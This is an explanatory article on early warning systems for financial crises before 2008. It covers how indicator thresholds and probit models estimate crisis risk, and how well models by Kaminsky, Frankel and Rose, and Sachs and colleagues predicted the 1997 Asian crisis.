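# Early warning systems for financial crises and their record before 2008

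## What is an early warning system for a financial crisis?

An early warning system for financial crises is a fixed procedure that uses economic data to assess the risk that a country will have a crisis within a set period, often the next 24 months. The data are indicators that economists expect to change before a crisis, such as the growth of bank credit or the size of a central bank's foreign currency reserves. In the simplest systems, each indicator has a threshold, and a reading beyond it counts as a signal. Other systems combine all the indicators into a single probability. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors its member countries' economies, developed and tested such systems from the late 1990s, as did central banks, universities and investment banks.

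An early warning system follows a fixed procedure because judgement is prone to bias. Eduardo Borensztein, who led the IMF's early warning research, gave the example of South Korea at *Anticipating Crises*, an IMF forum in November 2001. He said analysts tended to regard Korea as a success story that would never get into trouble, whereas a mechanical reading of some of its numbers would have shown that it was very vulnerable. He also conceded that a mechanical procedure takes no account of events outside its data.

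### Currency, banking and sovereign debt crises

A currency crisis is a sharp fall in the value of a country's currency. Claessens and Kose, in *Financial Crises*, also count a speculative attack that the currency survives, if the government has to spend a large part of its reserves, raise interest rates steeply or restrict the movement of capital to resist it. Britain had a currency crisis in 1992, when speculators forced it to give up the exchange rate it had promised to keep against other European currencies. Researchers who need one rule for every country use a numerical threshold. Laeven and Valencia (2018), in *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited*, require a fall against the US dollar of at least 30 percent within a year, and at least 10 percentage points more than the previous year's fall.

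In a banking crisis, depositors run, banks fail, or the state steps in on a large scale to stop them from failing. No single price measures this, so the definition takes more judgement. Laeven and Valencia require significant distress in the banking system and at least three of six government measures, which include nationalisations, guarantees of bank debts and emergency lending above 5 percent of deposits and foreign liabilities. Very severe losses are enough on their own. Latvia met that standard in 1995, when banks with 40 percent of the financial system's assets closed.

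A sovereign debt crisis occurs when a government stops paying its private creditors or makes them accept new terms, as Greece did in 2012.

Laeven and Valencia count 236 currency crises, 151 banking crises and about 75 sovereign debt crises from 1970 to 2017. In 11 cases, a country had all three at nearly the same time. Currency crises were most frequent in the year after a banking crisis began.

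A model built to predict one type of crisis may miss another. *Anticipating the Next Crisis*, an IMF article (2009), treats choosing the event to predict as the first step in building a system. Everything later depends on that choice, because the statistical work selects the indicators that moved before that event in the past. Some indicators are useful for more than one type. In the studies that Claessens and Kose review, an overvalued exchange rate and falling share prices tended to precede both currency and banking crises. But a large money supply relative to reserves was among the better predictors of currency crises, while a rise in real interest rates was among those for banking crises. In *Predicting Sovereign Debt Crises*, Schimmelpfennig, Roubini and Manasse (2003) built a separate model for government defaults, with its own definition of the event and its own measures of whether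 a state could pay. Hellwig (2021) found that even public debt, an obvious candidate, helped to predict fiscal crises only to the extent that the government owed the money abroad.

Kristin Forbes, an economist then at MIT and the US Treasury, described at the IMF forum how badly such a mismatch can mislead. She had compared three models that investment banks published for 16 emerging markets (middle-income countries open to foreign investors). Between August and October 2001 the average vulnerability score fell in all three, even though the 11 September attacks had taken place, forecasts of world growth had dropped, and many of these countries were paying more to borrow. Forbes explained that the models predicted depreciations, some as mild as 5 percent. Many of the currencies had already fallen by October, so a further fall had become less likely. The models worked as designed, but a finance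 minister worried about foreign loans or weak banks would have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

The gap is widest for rich countries. Laeven and Valencia note that these countries seldom have currency crises and had hardly any during the global financial crisis, partly because other countries hold some of their currencies as reserves. A currency-crisis model could correctly give no signal for such a country while its banks were collapsing.

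### Mexico, Asia and the origins of the field

Economists had theories of currency crises by the end of the 1970s, but they only began trying to forecast crises systematically in the 1990s. Mexico's peso collapsed in December 1994. In June 1995 the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial economies, met in Halifax, Canada, and called for "an improved early warning system" (G7, 1995). They wanted the IMF to watch national policies and financial markets more closely and governments to disclose more to investors, but had no statistical model in mind. Researchers developed the models, and Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, name the Mexican crisis as the immediate inspiration for much of that work.

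In July 1997 Thailand devalued its currency, and by the end of the year the Korean won and the Indonesian rupiah had also collapsed. Economists had called these countries "miracles". In 1998 output fell by 15.3 percent in Indonesia, 8 percent in Thailand and 7 percent in Korea. According to *Anticipating Balance of Payments Crises* (Pattillo, Berg and colleagues, 2000), the IMF was interested in early warning systems because such crises had become more frequent and more severe in developing countries, and their effects had spread to other countries, even advanced economies. From 1999 IMF staff followed the forecasts of several models as they came out, according to *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2004).

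Financial markets gave little warning of the Mexican and Asian crises. Investors who fear a devaluation demand higher interest to hold a currency, so the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates should widen before a crisis. *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises* (Berg and Pattillo, 2000), an IMF pamphlet for general readers, reports that the gap did not widen significantly before the Mexican crisis. Nor did currency traders raise their expectations of a devaluation in the months before the collapse in either Mexico or Thailand. In the Asian countries that later fell into crisis, the extra interest that borrowers paid on dollar debt was still shrinking, and credit ratings were generally improving, until at least the beginning of 1997. This was a strong argument for trying other ways to predict crises, but it also suggested that the task was hard, since people with a great deal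 of money at stake had failed at it.

### Which country, when, and how badly

A forecast of a crisis can identify which countries are vulnerable, predict when the crisis will start, or estimate how much damage it will do. A model that does one of these well may be useless for the others.

It is easier to identify vulnerable countries than to predict when a crisis will hit them. *Anticipating the Next Crisis* describes nearly all crises as the combination of an underlying vulnerability, such as a credit bubble or heavy borrowing in foreign currency, and a specific trigger. Vulnerabilities build up over years and show up in economic statistics. The trigger may be an election, a rise in foreign interest rates or a crisis in a neighboring country.

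In the earliest models of currency crises, a government prints money to cover its deficits while promising a fixed exchange rate. Its reserves run down, and speculators who see this happening attack the currency at a time that an economist could in principle calculate. Later models allow for self-fulfilling attacks, in which each investor sells because he expects the others to sell. If nobody started selling, the same country could keep its exchange rate fixed for years. Berg and Pattillo explain in their 1999 paper that the date of such an attack is essentially unpredictable, but that it may still be possible to tell whether a country is vulnerable enough for an attack to succeed.

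Korea and Indonesia in 1997 look like cases where a model could identify the vulnerable countries but not when the crisis would come. IMF researchers later applied a model with five indicators to the Asian crises, and the estimated probability of a crisis in these two countries was high and fairly stable through most of 1996 and early 1997. The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, since economists had come to emphasise the most important indicator, short-term foreign debt relative to reserves, largely because of Asia. The forecasting horizon also matters because timing is hard to predict. Borensztein argued at the 2001 forum that predicting crises one to three months ahead, as the investment banks' models tried to do, is much harder than predicting them over one or two years.

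How bad a crisis will be depends on what one measures. Berg and Pattillo ranked countries in 1997 by the worst monthly value of an index that combines the fall of the currency with the loss of reserves. The index measures pressure on the currency but gives little information about lost output or the cost to taxpayers. Laeven and Valencia find that banking crises in high-income countries tend to cause larger output losses than those in poorer countries but have a lower direct cost to the state (a median of 6.7 percent of national income, against 10 percent). Their earlier study, *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (2013), found that sovereign debt crises tended to cause the largest output losses and currency crises the smallest.

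### Counting successes and failures

Suppose a system either issues a signal or doesn't for each country in each month, and a crisis either follows or doesn't within the crisis window, the period the signal is meant to cover. There are then four possible outcomes.

| | Crisis within the window | No crisis within the window |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | Correct signal | False alarm |
| **No signal** | Missed crisis | Correct silence |

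A lower threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms, so where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of error does to the user. Deutsche Bank's model, the Alarm Clock, estimated the chance of a large fall in a currency over the coming month. Peter Garber of Deutsche Bank told the 2001 forum that, for falls of 10 percent or more, an investor should get out when the probability reached only about 2.1 percent. The bank chose that figure because it would have earned the most money on past data. A government that had to adopt an austerity budget at every signal would want a much higher threshold.

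The share of correct answers is a poor measure of success because crises are uncommon. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often crises occur in the sample. One of the tests that Berg and Pattillo ran in 1999 had 460 observations, each covering one country in one month, and a crisis followed within 24 months in 122 of them. A system that never gave a signal would have been right in the other 338, or 73 percent of the time. One version of a model they tested, set to signal only when the probability of a crisis exceeded 50 percent, gave no signals and got this same score.

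When crises are rare, even a good model can produce more false alarms than correct signals. Chui (2002), in *Leading indicators of balance-of-payments crises*, cites a data set of annual observations with 70 currency crashes among 803 cases, a base rate of just under 9 percent. A system that gave a signal before 80 percent of the crashes and in 20 percent of the calm cases would produce 56 correct signals and about 147 false alarms, so more than seven in ten signals would be wrong. The system would still be worth having, because a crash would follow 28 percent of its signals, about three times the base rate. Chui uses the same comparison to test indicators, treating one as informative only if crises follow its signals more often than they occur in the whole sample.

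### Testing on the past and on the future

The choice of test data also matters. In-sample testing measures how well a model fits the crises its builders used to construct it. Out-of-sample testing applies the finished model to data its builders did not use, usually from later years.

It is easy to build a model that fits the crises in its sample, because there are few crises to learn from and many possible variables. Chui mentions a survey of 28 studies, all from before the Asian crisis, that covered 46 different variables. A researcher who tries enough combinations will find one that fits the past by luck. Borensztein acknowledged this criticism at the 2001 forum and thought the only answer to it was performance outside the sample.

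A fair out-of-sample test uses only information that was available at the time. An economist running a model with a 24-month window in April 1997, just before the Thai crisis, could not yet know whether a crisis would follow within two years of any month after April 1995. Berg and Pattillo point out that she could therefore have used only data up to that month to set the model's thresholds.

Models do worse on new data partly because of luck and partly because the causes of crises change. The debt crisis that began in 1982 followed large budget deficits and a steep rise in US interest rates. Before its crisis in 1994, Mexico had built up short-term debt in dollars. Most of the Asian countries in crisis in 1997 had sound budgets and modest inflation, but had problems in their banks and in companies that had borrowed too much. Berg and Pattillo tested models against the Asian crisis, and none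 of those built beforehand included the ratio of short-term foreign debt to reserves.

### The crisis of 2007–08

Banking crises were unusually rare in the mid-2000s, according to Laeven and Valencia, and most of those since 1970 had struck low- and middle-income countries. The next one started in the United States, and the IMF gave no clear warning of it. US house prices peaked in 2006. In 2007 losses mounted on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, and from August banks became reluctant to lend to one another because they could not tell who held the losses. Many commentators had noticed how fast house prices were rising, according to the IMF article of 2009. Fewer had understood that a fairly small problem in mortgages could spread to the whole of finance through the shadow banking system, which consisted of investment banks and other lightly regulated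 firms that had borrowed heavily. Claessens and Kose (2013) note in *Financial crises* that people first called these events the subprime crisis. That name no longer fitted after September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the crisis became global.

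## How do the models turn economic indicators into a warning?

The best-known systems before 2008 either counted the signals from separate indicators or combined all the indicators in one equation. Other models estimated which countries a shock would hurt most, without trying to predict when it would come.

### The signals approach

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) sets out the standard threshold method, known as the signals approach. Berg and Pattillo, who rebuilt the method to test it, describe how it works.

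The model builders first decide which past months count as crises. For each country they compute a monthly index, a weighted average of the percentage fall in the currency and the percentage fall in the central bank's reserves. The weights give the two parts equal variance so that the more volatile one doesn't dominate. A month counts as a crisis if the index is more than three standard deviations above its mean. The standard deviation measures how far monthly values usually are from the mean. Because the index includes reserves, it can also detect speculative attacks that failed.

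Kaminsky and colleagues chose 15 indicators, guided by theory and by what data countries published monthly. Six concern a country's dealings with the rest of the world: reserves, imports, exports, the terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices), the real exchange rate, and the gap between foreign and domestic real interest rates. Seven concern money and banking: domestic credit relative to GDP, bank deposits, the real interest rate on deposits, the ratio of lending rates to deposit rates, the money multiplier (broad money relative to the money the central bank creates), money in excess of what output and inflation would explain, and broad money relative to reserves. The other two are output and share prices. The model uses the change over the past year for most of the 15.

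The real exchange rate adjusts the currency's value for prices at home and abroad. When it is far above its trend, exporters lose customers, and investors start to expect a devaluation. Broad money is mainly cash and bank deposits, which residents may try to change into foreign currency in a panic, so its ratio to reserves shows how well the central bank could meet that demand. Falling output and share prices matter because bank panics tend to follow recessions that end a long credit boom, as *Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky, 2000) explains.

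The thresholds are percentiles of each country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the model issues a signal in any month when credit growth is among the highest 20 percent of readings for that country. The percentile is the same for every country, but the value it corresponds to differs. Kaminsky gives the example of a 30 percent fall in share prices over a year, which may be normal in an emerging economy with a small stock market and a sign of serious recession in an industrial country.

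Furman and Stiglitz (1998) objected that percentiles exaggerate the danger in countries with a calm past, where even a small rise in the real exchange rate looks extreme. Berg and Pattillo checked this and found that the model did not systematically predict too many crises in calm countries within its sample. They also noted that a doctor looking for illness may ask whether a patient has lost weight rather than how the weight compares with a standard chart, an analogy they credit to Stiglitz himself. But an indicator with an 80th-percentile threshold will signal in about a fifth of the months in every country in the sample, even one that never had a crisis.

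The last step is to choose the percentile. Researchers sort every month in the sample by whether the indicator signalled and whether a crisis followed within 24 months. The figures below are an invented example for an indicator with 1,000 months of data.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A = 45 | B = 51 |
| **No signal** | C = 135 | D = 769 |

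The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm months with a signal, divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)]

Here the indicator signalled in 6.2 percent of the calm months and 25 percent of the pre-crisis months, so the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that signals were equally common in both, which would make the indicator useless. Kaminsky describes testing a wide range of thresholds for each indicator and choosing the one with the lowest ratio.

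### Which indicators gave the best signals

Berg and Pattillo estimated the ratios for currency crises in 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. In *Early Warning System*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) estimated them for 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises in 25 countries. The table shows selected ratios from both.

| Indicator | Currency crises, Berg and Pattillo | Currency crises, Reinhart and colleagues | Banking crises, Reinhart and colleagues |
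|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate (deviation from trend) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Broad money relative to reserves (growth) | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Reserves | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Exports | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Real interest rate | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Domestic credit relative to GDP (growth) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Money multiplier | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Output | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
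| Imports | 1.16 | 0.87 | 1.75 |
| Share prices | 1.59 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Bank deposits | 1.63 | 1.32 | 0.73 |

The real exchange rate ranks first in every column. Share prices rank second for Reinhart and colleagues but close to last for Berg and Pattillo, and the choice of countries doesn't explain the difference. Using the original study's 20 countries, Berg and Pattillo got a ratio of 1.81 for share prices, where Kaminsky and colleagues had reported 0.47, and 1.23 for output, where the original figure was 0.52. They could not reproduce 14 of the 76 original crisis dates, and they found that seemingly small revisions to the IMF's published statistics could change the results a great deal. Reinhart and colleagues confirm the original ranking, but two of the three had also built the original model, so the check is not fully independent. The evidence seems to have been solid for the real exchange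 rate, reserves and exports, but not for share prices and output.

Berg and Pattillo also tried two measures that economists had discussed before 1997 but the original model lacked. The current account balance relative to GDP, which shows how far a country depends on foreign money to pay for its imports, had a ratio of 0.42. The level, rather than the growth, of broad money relative to reserves had a ratio of 0.45.

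Banking crises were harder to predict, and the money multiplier became one of the best indicators. Reinhart and colleagues attribute this to financial liberalisation, which often comes before a banking crisis. Governments that liberalise usually cut the reserves that banks must hold, which makes the multiplier jump. The growth of credit relative to GDP, whose deviation from trend regulators would later watch closely, scored a poor 0.89. Even these results may overstate how well the indicators predicted crises. Kaminsky centred the 24-month window for banking crises on the date the crisis began, because the worst usually comes some time after the first bank closures. Some of the signals she counted as correct therefore came after the trouble had started.

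Rojas-Suarez (1998), as reported by Reinhart and colleagues, tested indicators on individual banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. The gap between lending and deposit rates had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, a standard measure of a bank's soundness, scored 2.86, which means that a bank with an alarming capital ratio was less likely than others to get into trouble.

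The sample of countries limits what these ratios can show. The 20 countries in the original study included Denmark, Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden, but neither the United States nor Britain. Berg and Pattillo dropped the five European countries because they were interested in emerging markets.

### From a signal to the probability of a crisis

The probability of a crisis after a signal depends on both the noise-to-signal ratio and the base rate, p, which is the share of all months that fall within 24 months before a crisis. The noise-to-signal ratio, w, is n/s, where n is the share of calm months with a signal and s is the share of pre-crisis months with a signal.

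Correct signals then make up p × s of all months, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × n. The probability of a crisis after a signal is the correct signals divided by all signals:

P(crisis | signal) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)n]

Dividing the top and bottom by s gives

P(crisis | signal) = p / [p + w(1 − p)]

In Berg and Pattillo's sample, 1,229 of 6,860 monthly observations came within 24 months before a crisis, so the base rate p was about 18 percent. The real exchange rate had a ratio w of 0.25, so the formula gives the probability of a crisis after a signal as 0.18/(0.18 + 0.25 × 0.82), or about 47 percent. This agrees with their direct count, in which that probability was 29 percentage points above the base rate.

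In a country that has a crisis once in 50 years, only 24 of 600 months are pre-crisis months, so p is 4 percent. An equally good indicator gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.25 × 0.96), or about 14 percent.

The indicator is just as informative in the second case, because a signal still multiplies the odds of a crisis by four, but the odds start much lower. For a signal to make a crisis more likely than not, w has to be below p/(1 − p). This threshold is 0.22 when the base rate is 18 percent, and the real exchange rate's w is only slightly above it. When the base rate is 4 percent, the threshold is 0.042, so signals would have to be 24 times as common before crises as in calm periods, a ratio that no indicator in the table comes close to.

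The results of Reinhart and colleagues show the same effect in real data. After a signal from the real exchange rate, a currency crisis followed 62 percent of the time and a banking crisis 24 percent of the time. The indicator was less accurate for banking crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.35 compared with 0.22 for currency crises. But most of the gap came from the lower base rate of banking crises, about 10 percent compared with about 27 percent. If the indicator had been as accurate for banking crises as for currency crises, a signal would still have meant only a 33 percent chance of a banking crisis.

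### Combining the signals

When an economy is in trouble, several indicators usually worsen at once. Kaminsky found that the average number of signals was 70 percent higher in the two years before a currency crisis than in calm periods. She tried four ways of adding the signals up. The simplest was to count them. The second gave extreme readings twice the weight of mild ones. The third counted every indicator that had signalled in the current month or the previous eight, since reserves may collapse in one month and exports in the next. The fourth weighted each signal by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. With Berg and Pattillo's figures, a signal from the real exchange rate would add 1/0.25 = 4 to the total, and one from credit growth would add 1/0.78 = 1.3.

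To turn the total into a probability, Kaminsky looked up all past months with a similar total and calculated how often a crisis had followed within 24 months. The version weighted by accuracy performed best. The probability of a currency crisis came close to 100 percent at the highest totals, while the probability of a banking crisis never rose much above 40 percent.

These composites were better at showing that an economy was fragile than at showing when a crisis would start. The number of signals increased only slightly as a currency crisis approached, and the average for the last six months before it was not very different from the average for the first six months of the window. A government therefore could not use the count to tell whether a crisis was two months away or twenty.

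The method also discards information, because it treats credit growth just above the threshold the same as credit growth far above it, unless the system adds a separate class for extreme readings. The researchers test each indicator on its own, so the composite can count the same problem twice. For instance, a fall in reserves lowers the reserves indicator and also raises the ratio of broad money to reserves.

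### Probit and logit models

A probit or logit model avoids both problems by estimating the effects of all the indicators together. It multiplies each indicator by a weight, adds the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the weights that make the crises and calm periods in the sample most likely. If two indicators carry much the same information, the model divides the effect between them.

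Probit and logit models differ only in the curve that converts a country's score into a probability. Probit uses the cumulative normal distribution, and logit uses the function 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the score. In a probit model, a score of −2 corresponds to a probability of about 2 percent, −1 to 16 percent and 0 to 50 percent. The same deterioration in an indicator therefore adds much more risk in a country that is already weak than in a sound one, and no threshold marks the start of danger. Berg and Pattillo compared probit models with the signals approach, using the same data and definition of a crisis. They found little support for the idea that crossing a particular threshold matters, and the probit models generally gave better forecasts.

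Frankel and Rose (1996) built an early probit model of currency crashes, using annual data for more than 100 developing countries from 1971 to 1992. They defined a crash as a fall in the currency of at least 25 percent that also exceeded the previous year's change by at least 10 percent. They left out failed attacks on currencies because changes in reserves are an unreliable measure of how hard a central bank is defending its currency, and because many governments had controlled interest rates for long periods.

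Annual data allowed the researchers to study what kind of foreign money a country had taken in, which monthly statistics rarely cover. They expected crashes to be more common where little of this money was direct investment, such as foreign-owned factories, and where much of the debt was short-term, carried variable interest rates or came from commercial banks. The results supported their expectation about direct investment. Crashes were also more likely when output grew slowly, domestic credit grew fast and foreign interest rates were high.

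Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the model on a smaller group of countries with data up to 1996, after correcting an error in the original exchange rate measure. For a country with average readings, one more percentage point of overvaluation raised the estimated probability of a crash by 0.17 percentage points, and a one-point rise in foreign interest rates raised it by 1 point. The model also associated a larger government budget surplus with a higher risk of a crash, the opposite of what the early theories of currency crises predict. The weights measure correlations in the sample and may not be a guide to policy.

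Annual data can also miss a crash in the year it happens. The Asian currencies fell so late in 1997 that none of the countries met the definition of a crash for that year. Because crashes are rare, the estimated probabilities are usually low. The original sample had 69 crashes among 780 observations, and the model gave a probability above 50 percent only nine times, five of them before a crash.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1998) also related the chance of a banking crisis to several economic variables at once. Reinhart and colleagues report that in this study, growth, real interest rates, credit growth and broad money relative to reserves all helped to predict banking crises, but there was no evidence that budget deficits did. Eichengreen and Rose (1997), by contrast, found that budget deficits had predictive power and credit growth had little or none. There were so few banking crises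 to study that the results could depend on which countries and variables researchers chose.

### Which countries would a shock hit hardest?

After Mexico devalued its currency in December 1994, investors pulled money out of emerging markets around the world, but some countries suffered badly and others hardly at all. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco (1996) tried to explain this difference across 20 countries, without trying to predict when a crisis would occur.

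Their theory was that self-fulfilling attacks happen only in countries that are already weak. If a country's currency is overvalued, its banks are fragile, and it has too few reserves to pay every investor who wants to leave, each investor has good reason to leave before the others. Investors don't panic if a country has plenty of reserves, because it can pay everyone who wants to leave.

They measured the severity of the crisis (IND) by the loss of reserves and the fall of the currency from November 1994 to April 1995. Two variables were meant to explain it: RER, the change in the real exchange rate between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, and LB, the growth of lending to the private sector from 1990 to 1994, which stood in for weak banks. The equation was

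IND = β₁ + β₂RER + β₃LB + β₄(RER × DLR) + β₅(LB × DLR) + β₆(RER × DWF) + β₇(LB × DWF) + ε

DLR equals 1 for the quarter of countries with the lowest reserves relative to broad money, and 0 for the rest. DWF equals 1 for countries with weak fundamentals, defined as those outside the best quarter on either RER or LB. The last term, ε, is what the equation doesn't explain. In a country with ample reserves and strong fundamentals, a lending boom has the effect β₃. In a country with low reserves and weak fundamentals, the effect is β₃ + β₅ + β₇, which the theory predicts is positive.

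The equation explained 69 percent of the variation between countries, but it had seven coefficients and only 20 observations. When Berg and Pattillo used revised data and added three countries, the figure dropped to 44 percent and the coefficients changed substantially. Concentrating on one episode let the three economists test a more detailed theory than the other models allowed, but it left them with very little data.

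### The IMF's own model

One of the models that IMF staff followed from 1999 was a probit model of their own, called DCSD for historical reasons. Berg and Coke (2004), in *Autocorrelation-Corrected Standard Errors in Panel Probits*, list its five variables:

- the overvaluation of the real exchange rate
- the change in reserves over 12 months
- the change in exports over 12 months
- the current account balance relative to GDP
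- short-term foreign debt relative to reserves

The model borrows a good deal from the signals approach. It gives the probability of a currency crisis within 24 months, updates it every month, and measures each variable in percentiles of the country's own history, but it has no thresholds for individual indicators. IMF staff adapted it from an earlier model by Berg and Pattillo, which used broad money relative to reserves instead of short-term debt. The data used to estimate the new model run from 1985 to 1997 and include the Asian crisis.

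Monthly updates combined with a two-year window make such a model's estimates look more certain than they are. If a crisis is 22 months away this month, it will be 21 months away next month, and most indicators will barely have moved. A model that is wrong in one month will probably be wrong in the next for the same reason. The 5,025 monthly observations behind the Berg and Pattillo model therefore hold far less information than 5,025 independent cases would. Berg and Coke generated artificial data with the same persistence and found that the usual method understated the margin of error by a factor of up to four. After they corrected for this, only three of the five variables in the earlier model were still clearly significant. All five in the DCSD model remained significant, though some only marginally.

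### Where to set the threshold

To turn a probability into a warning, someone must decide how high it has to be before they act. Suppose that a false alarm causes a loss of F and a missed crisis causes a loss of M, where M counts only the damage that a timely warning would have prevented. If the probability of a crisis is q, the expected loss is qM from staying silent and (1 − q)F from giving a warning. A warning is therefore worthwhile when q is greater than F/(F + M). This threshold should be 50 percent if the two losses are equal, and 25 percent if M is three times F.

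Berg and Pattillo reported results at these two thresholds for the weighted composite of the signals approach, using the same data they had estimated it on. The bottom three rows of the table are calculated from their counts. The last two rows set the loss from one false alarm to 1 and treat each month as a separate decision.

| | Threshold of 50 percent | Threshold of 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signals (months) | 115 | 501 |
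| False alarms (months) | 90 | 841 |
| Pre-crisis months missed | 1,114 | 728 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Total cost if both errors cost the same | 1,204 | 1,569 |
| Total cost if a miss costs three times as much | 3,432 | 3,025 |

The higher threshold is better for a user who considers a missed month and a false alarm equally bad, although it barely improves on never giving a warning, which would result in a loss of 1,229. The lower threshold is better once the user considers a missed month about twice as bad as a false alarm.

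The higher threshold has the better noise-to-signal ratio regardless of how much harm missed crises and false alarms do, even though it misses 91 percent of the pre-crisis months. A stricter threshold reduces both correct signals and false alarms, and the ratio improves whenever false alarms fall by a larger proportion, however many crises go undetected. In the extreme case, an indicator crosses its threshold in only one month in 25 years of data, and a crisis happens to follow. With no false alarms, the ratio is zero, the best possible score, even though the system has missed every other crisis in the sample.

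In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, an earlier version of their article, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1997) said that they chose thresholds to balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises. The noise-to-signal ratio strikes a kind of balance, but it doesn't account for the harm each error does. The real exchange rate, for example, has the best ratio, but Kaminsky calls it "very conservative" because it seldom signals at all, even before crises. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, it correctly called 58 percent of currency crises, whereas the real interest rate, with a mediocre ratio of 0.77, called 89 percent. Researchers can rule out the most extreme thresholds before searching, but the limits they pick largely determine how many crises the system will catch.

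The relative costs of missed crises and false alarms matter most when crises are rare. In the country with one crisis in 50 years, a signal from a good indicator raised the probability of a crisis to only 14 percent, so a system with a 50 percent threshold would not issue a warning. Under the cost rule, the signal is still worth acting on if a missed crisis costs more than six times as much as a false alarm.

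## How well did the models predict crises before 2008?

The Asian crisis of 1997 was a good test of the early models because researchers had published several of them before it began. In 1999, Berg and Pattillo asked how useful three of these models would have been to an economist in late 1996. They chose the signals approach of Kaminsky and colleagues, the probit model of Frankel and Rose, and the equation that Sachs, Tornell and Velasco fitted to the aftermath of the Mexican crisis. They reproduced each model as closely as they could, updated the estimates with data from before the crisis, and compared the forecasts with what happened in 1997.

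### How many crises did the signals approach catch?

Berg and Pattillo applied the signals approach to 23 countries in each of the 20 months from May 1995 to December 1996, which gave 460 observations. The table shows the results when an estimated probability above 25 percent counts as a signal.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | 31 | 52 | 83 |
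| **No signal** | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| **Total** | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The model missed three quarters of the pre-crisis months. A crisis followed 37 percent of its signals (31 of 83), and the rest were false alarms. The signals were still somewhat informative, because a crisis followed only 24 percent of the months without a signal (91 of 377). With a threshold of 50 percent, the model signalled only six times and was correct five times, but it missed the other 117 pre-crisis months.

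The model performed worse on the new data than on the data used to build it. At the same 25 percent threshold, the share of pre-crisis months in which it signalled fell from 41 percent to 25 percent. False alarms stayed at 15 percent of calm months, so the noise-to-signal ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.61.

The figure of 37 percent also partly reflects how unusually frequent crises were during the test period. A crisis followed 27 percent of the observations in the test, compared with 18 percent in the earlier data. If the base rate had stayed at 18 percent, only about 26 percent of the signals from a model with the same noise-to-signal ratio would have been correct.

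Some governments would still have found such a model useful. It gave 31 correct signals and 52 false alarms, so it would have been better than no model for any government that considered a missed month at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

Berg and Pattillo calculated that uninformative signals would have produced such a strong result less than 2 percent of the time. But their test treats every month in every country as a separate case, a problem that Berg and Coke later also found in probit models. So the evidence that the model beat guesswork is probably weaker than the test suggests.

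### Which countries did the models rank as most vulnerable?

Berg and Pattillo also ranked the countries by their average estimated probability of a crisis during 1996, and compared this with a ranking by how severe the pressure on each currency was in 1997. The signals approach did better on this test. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and the forecasts explained 28 percent of the variance in the actual ranking.

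The table gives the ranks of six countries, with 1 as the most severe crisis or the highest estimated risk. The last column shows a version with two more indicators, the current account balance relative to GDP and the level of broad money relative to reserves.

| Country | Actual severity in 1997 | Signals approach | With two more indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Korea | 2 | 4 | 5 |
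| Indonesia | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Philippines | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Brazil | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Although the correlation across 23 countries was significant, the model's estimates were badly wrong for the countries that mattered most. The estimated probability of a crisis stayed below 17 percent throughout 1996 in Thailand and Indonesia, which had crises in 1997, as well as in Argentina and Mexico, which did not. It was consistently above 30 percent in Brazil and the Philippines, neither of which had a crisis under the model's definition. Brazil's currency collapsed in January 1999, too late to count, but the model may have been right that the country was vulnerable.

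The two extra indicators raised the explained variance to 36 percent and the share of pre-crisis months caught from 25 to 32 percent. Berg and Pattillo acknowledged, however, that adding the indicators made the test less pure.

Analysts did better than the original model on Thailand. Berg and Pattillo write in their 2000 pamphlet that IMF staff had become increasingly worried about the country by 1996 because of its growing current account deficit, bank failures and signs of an asset price bubble. But few observers expected a major crisis elsewhere in the region. In Korea, company profits had been falling steadily, and six of the 30 largest corporations had gone bankrupt by June 1997. The signals approach ranked Korea fourth, and its estimated probability of a crisis there was above 30 percent in the first half of 1996. Using both the model and analysts makes sense because they made different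 mistakes.

The other two models did not rank countries usefully. The forecasts from Frankel and Rose's model explained 11 percent of the variance across the 13 countries with enough data, which could easily have been chance, and they did even worse across a larger group of 25. The main version of the Sachs, Tornell and Velasco equation explained 1 percent, and the best alternative version explained 5 percent. Berg and Pattillo then re-estimated this equation on data from 1996 and 1997, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still did somewhat worse than the signals approach, which had used no data from the crisis.

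The comparison is somewhat uneven because only Kaminsky and colleagues designed their model for forecasting. Their signals approach also used a two-year forecast window, while the others used only about one year, but this doesn't explain the difference, because the signals approach worked about as well with a 12-month window.

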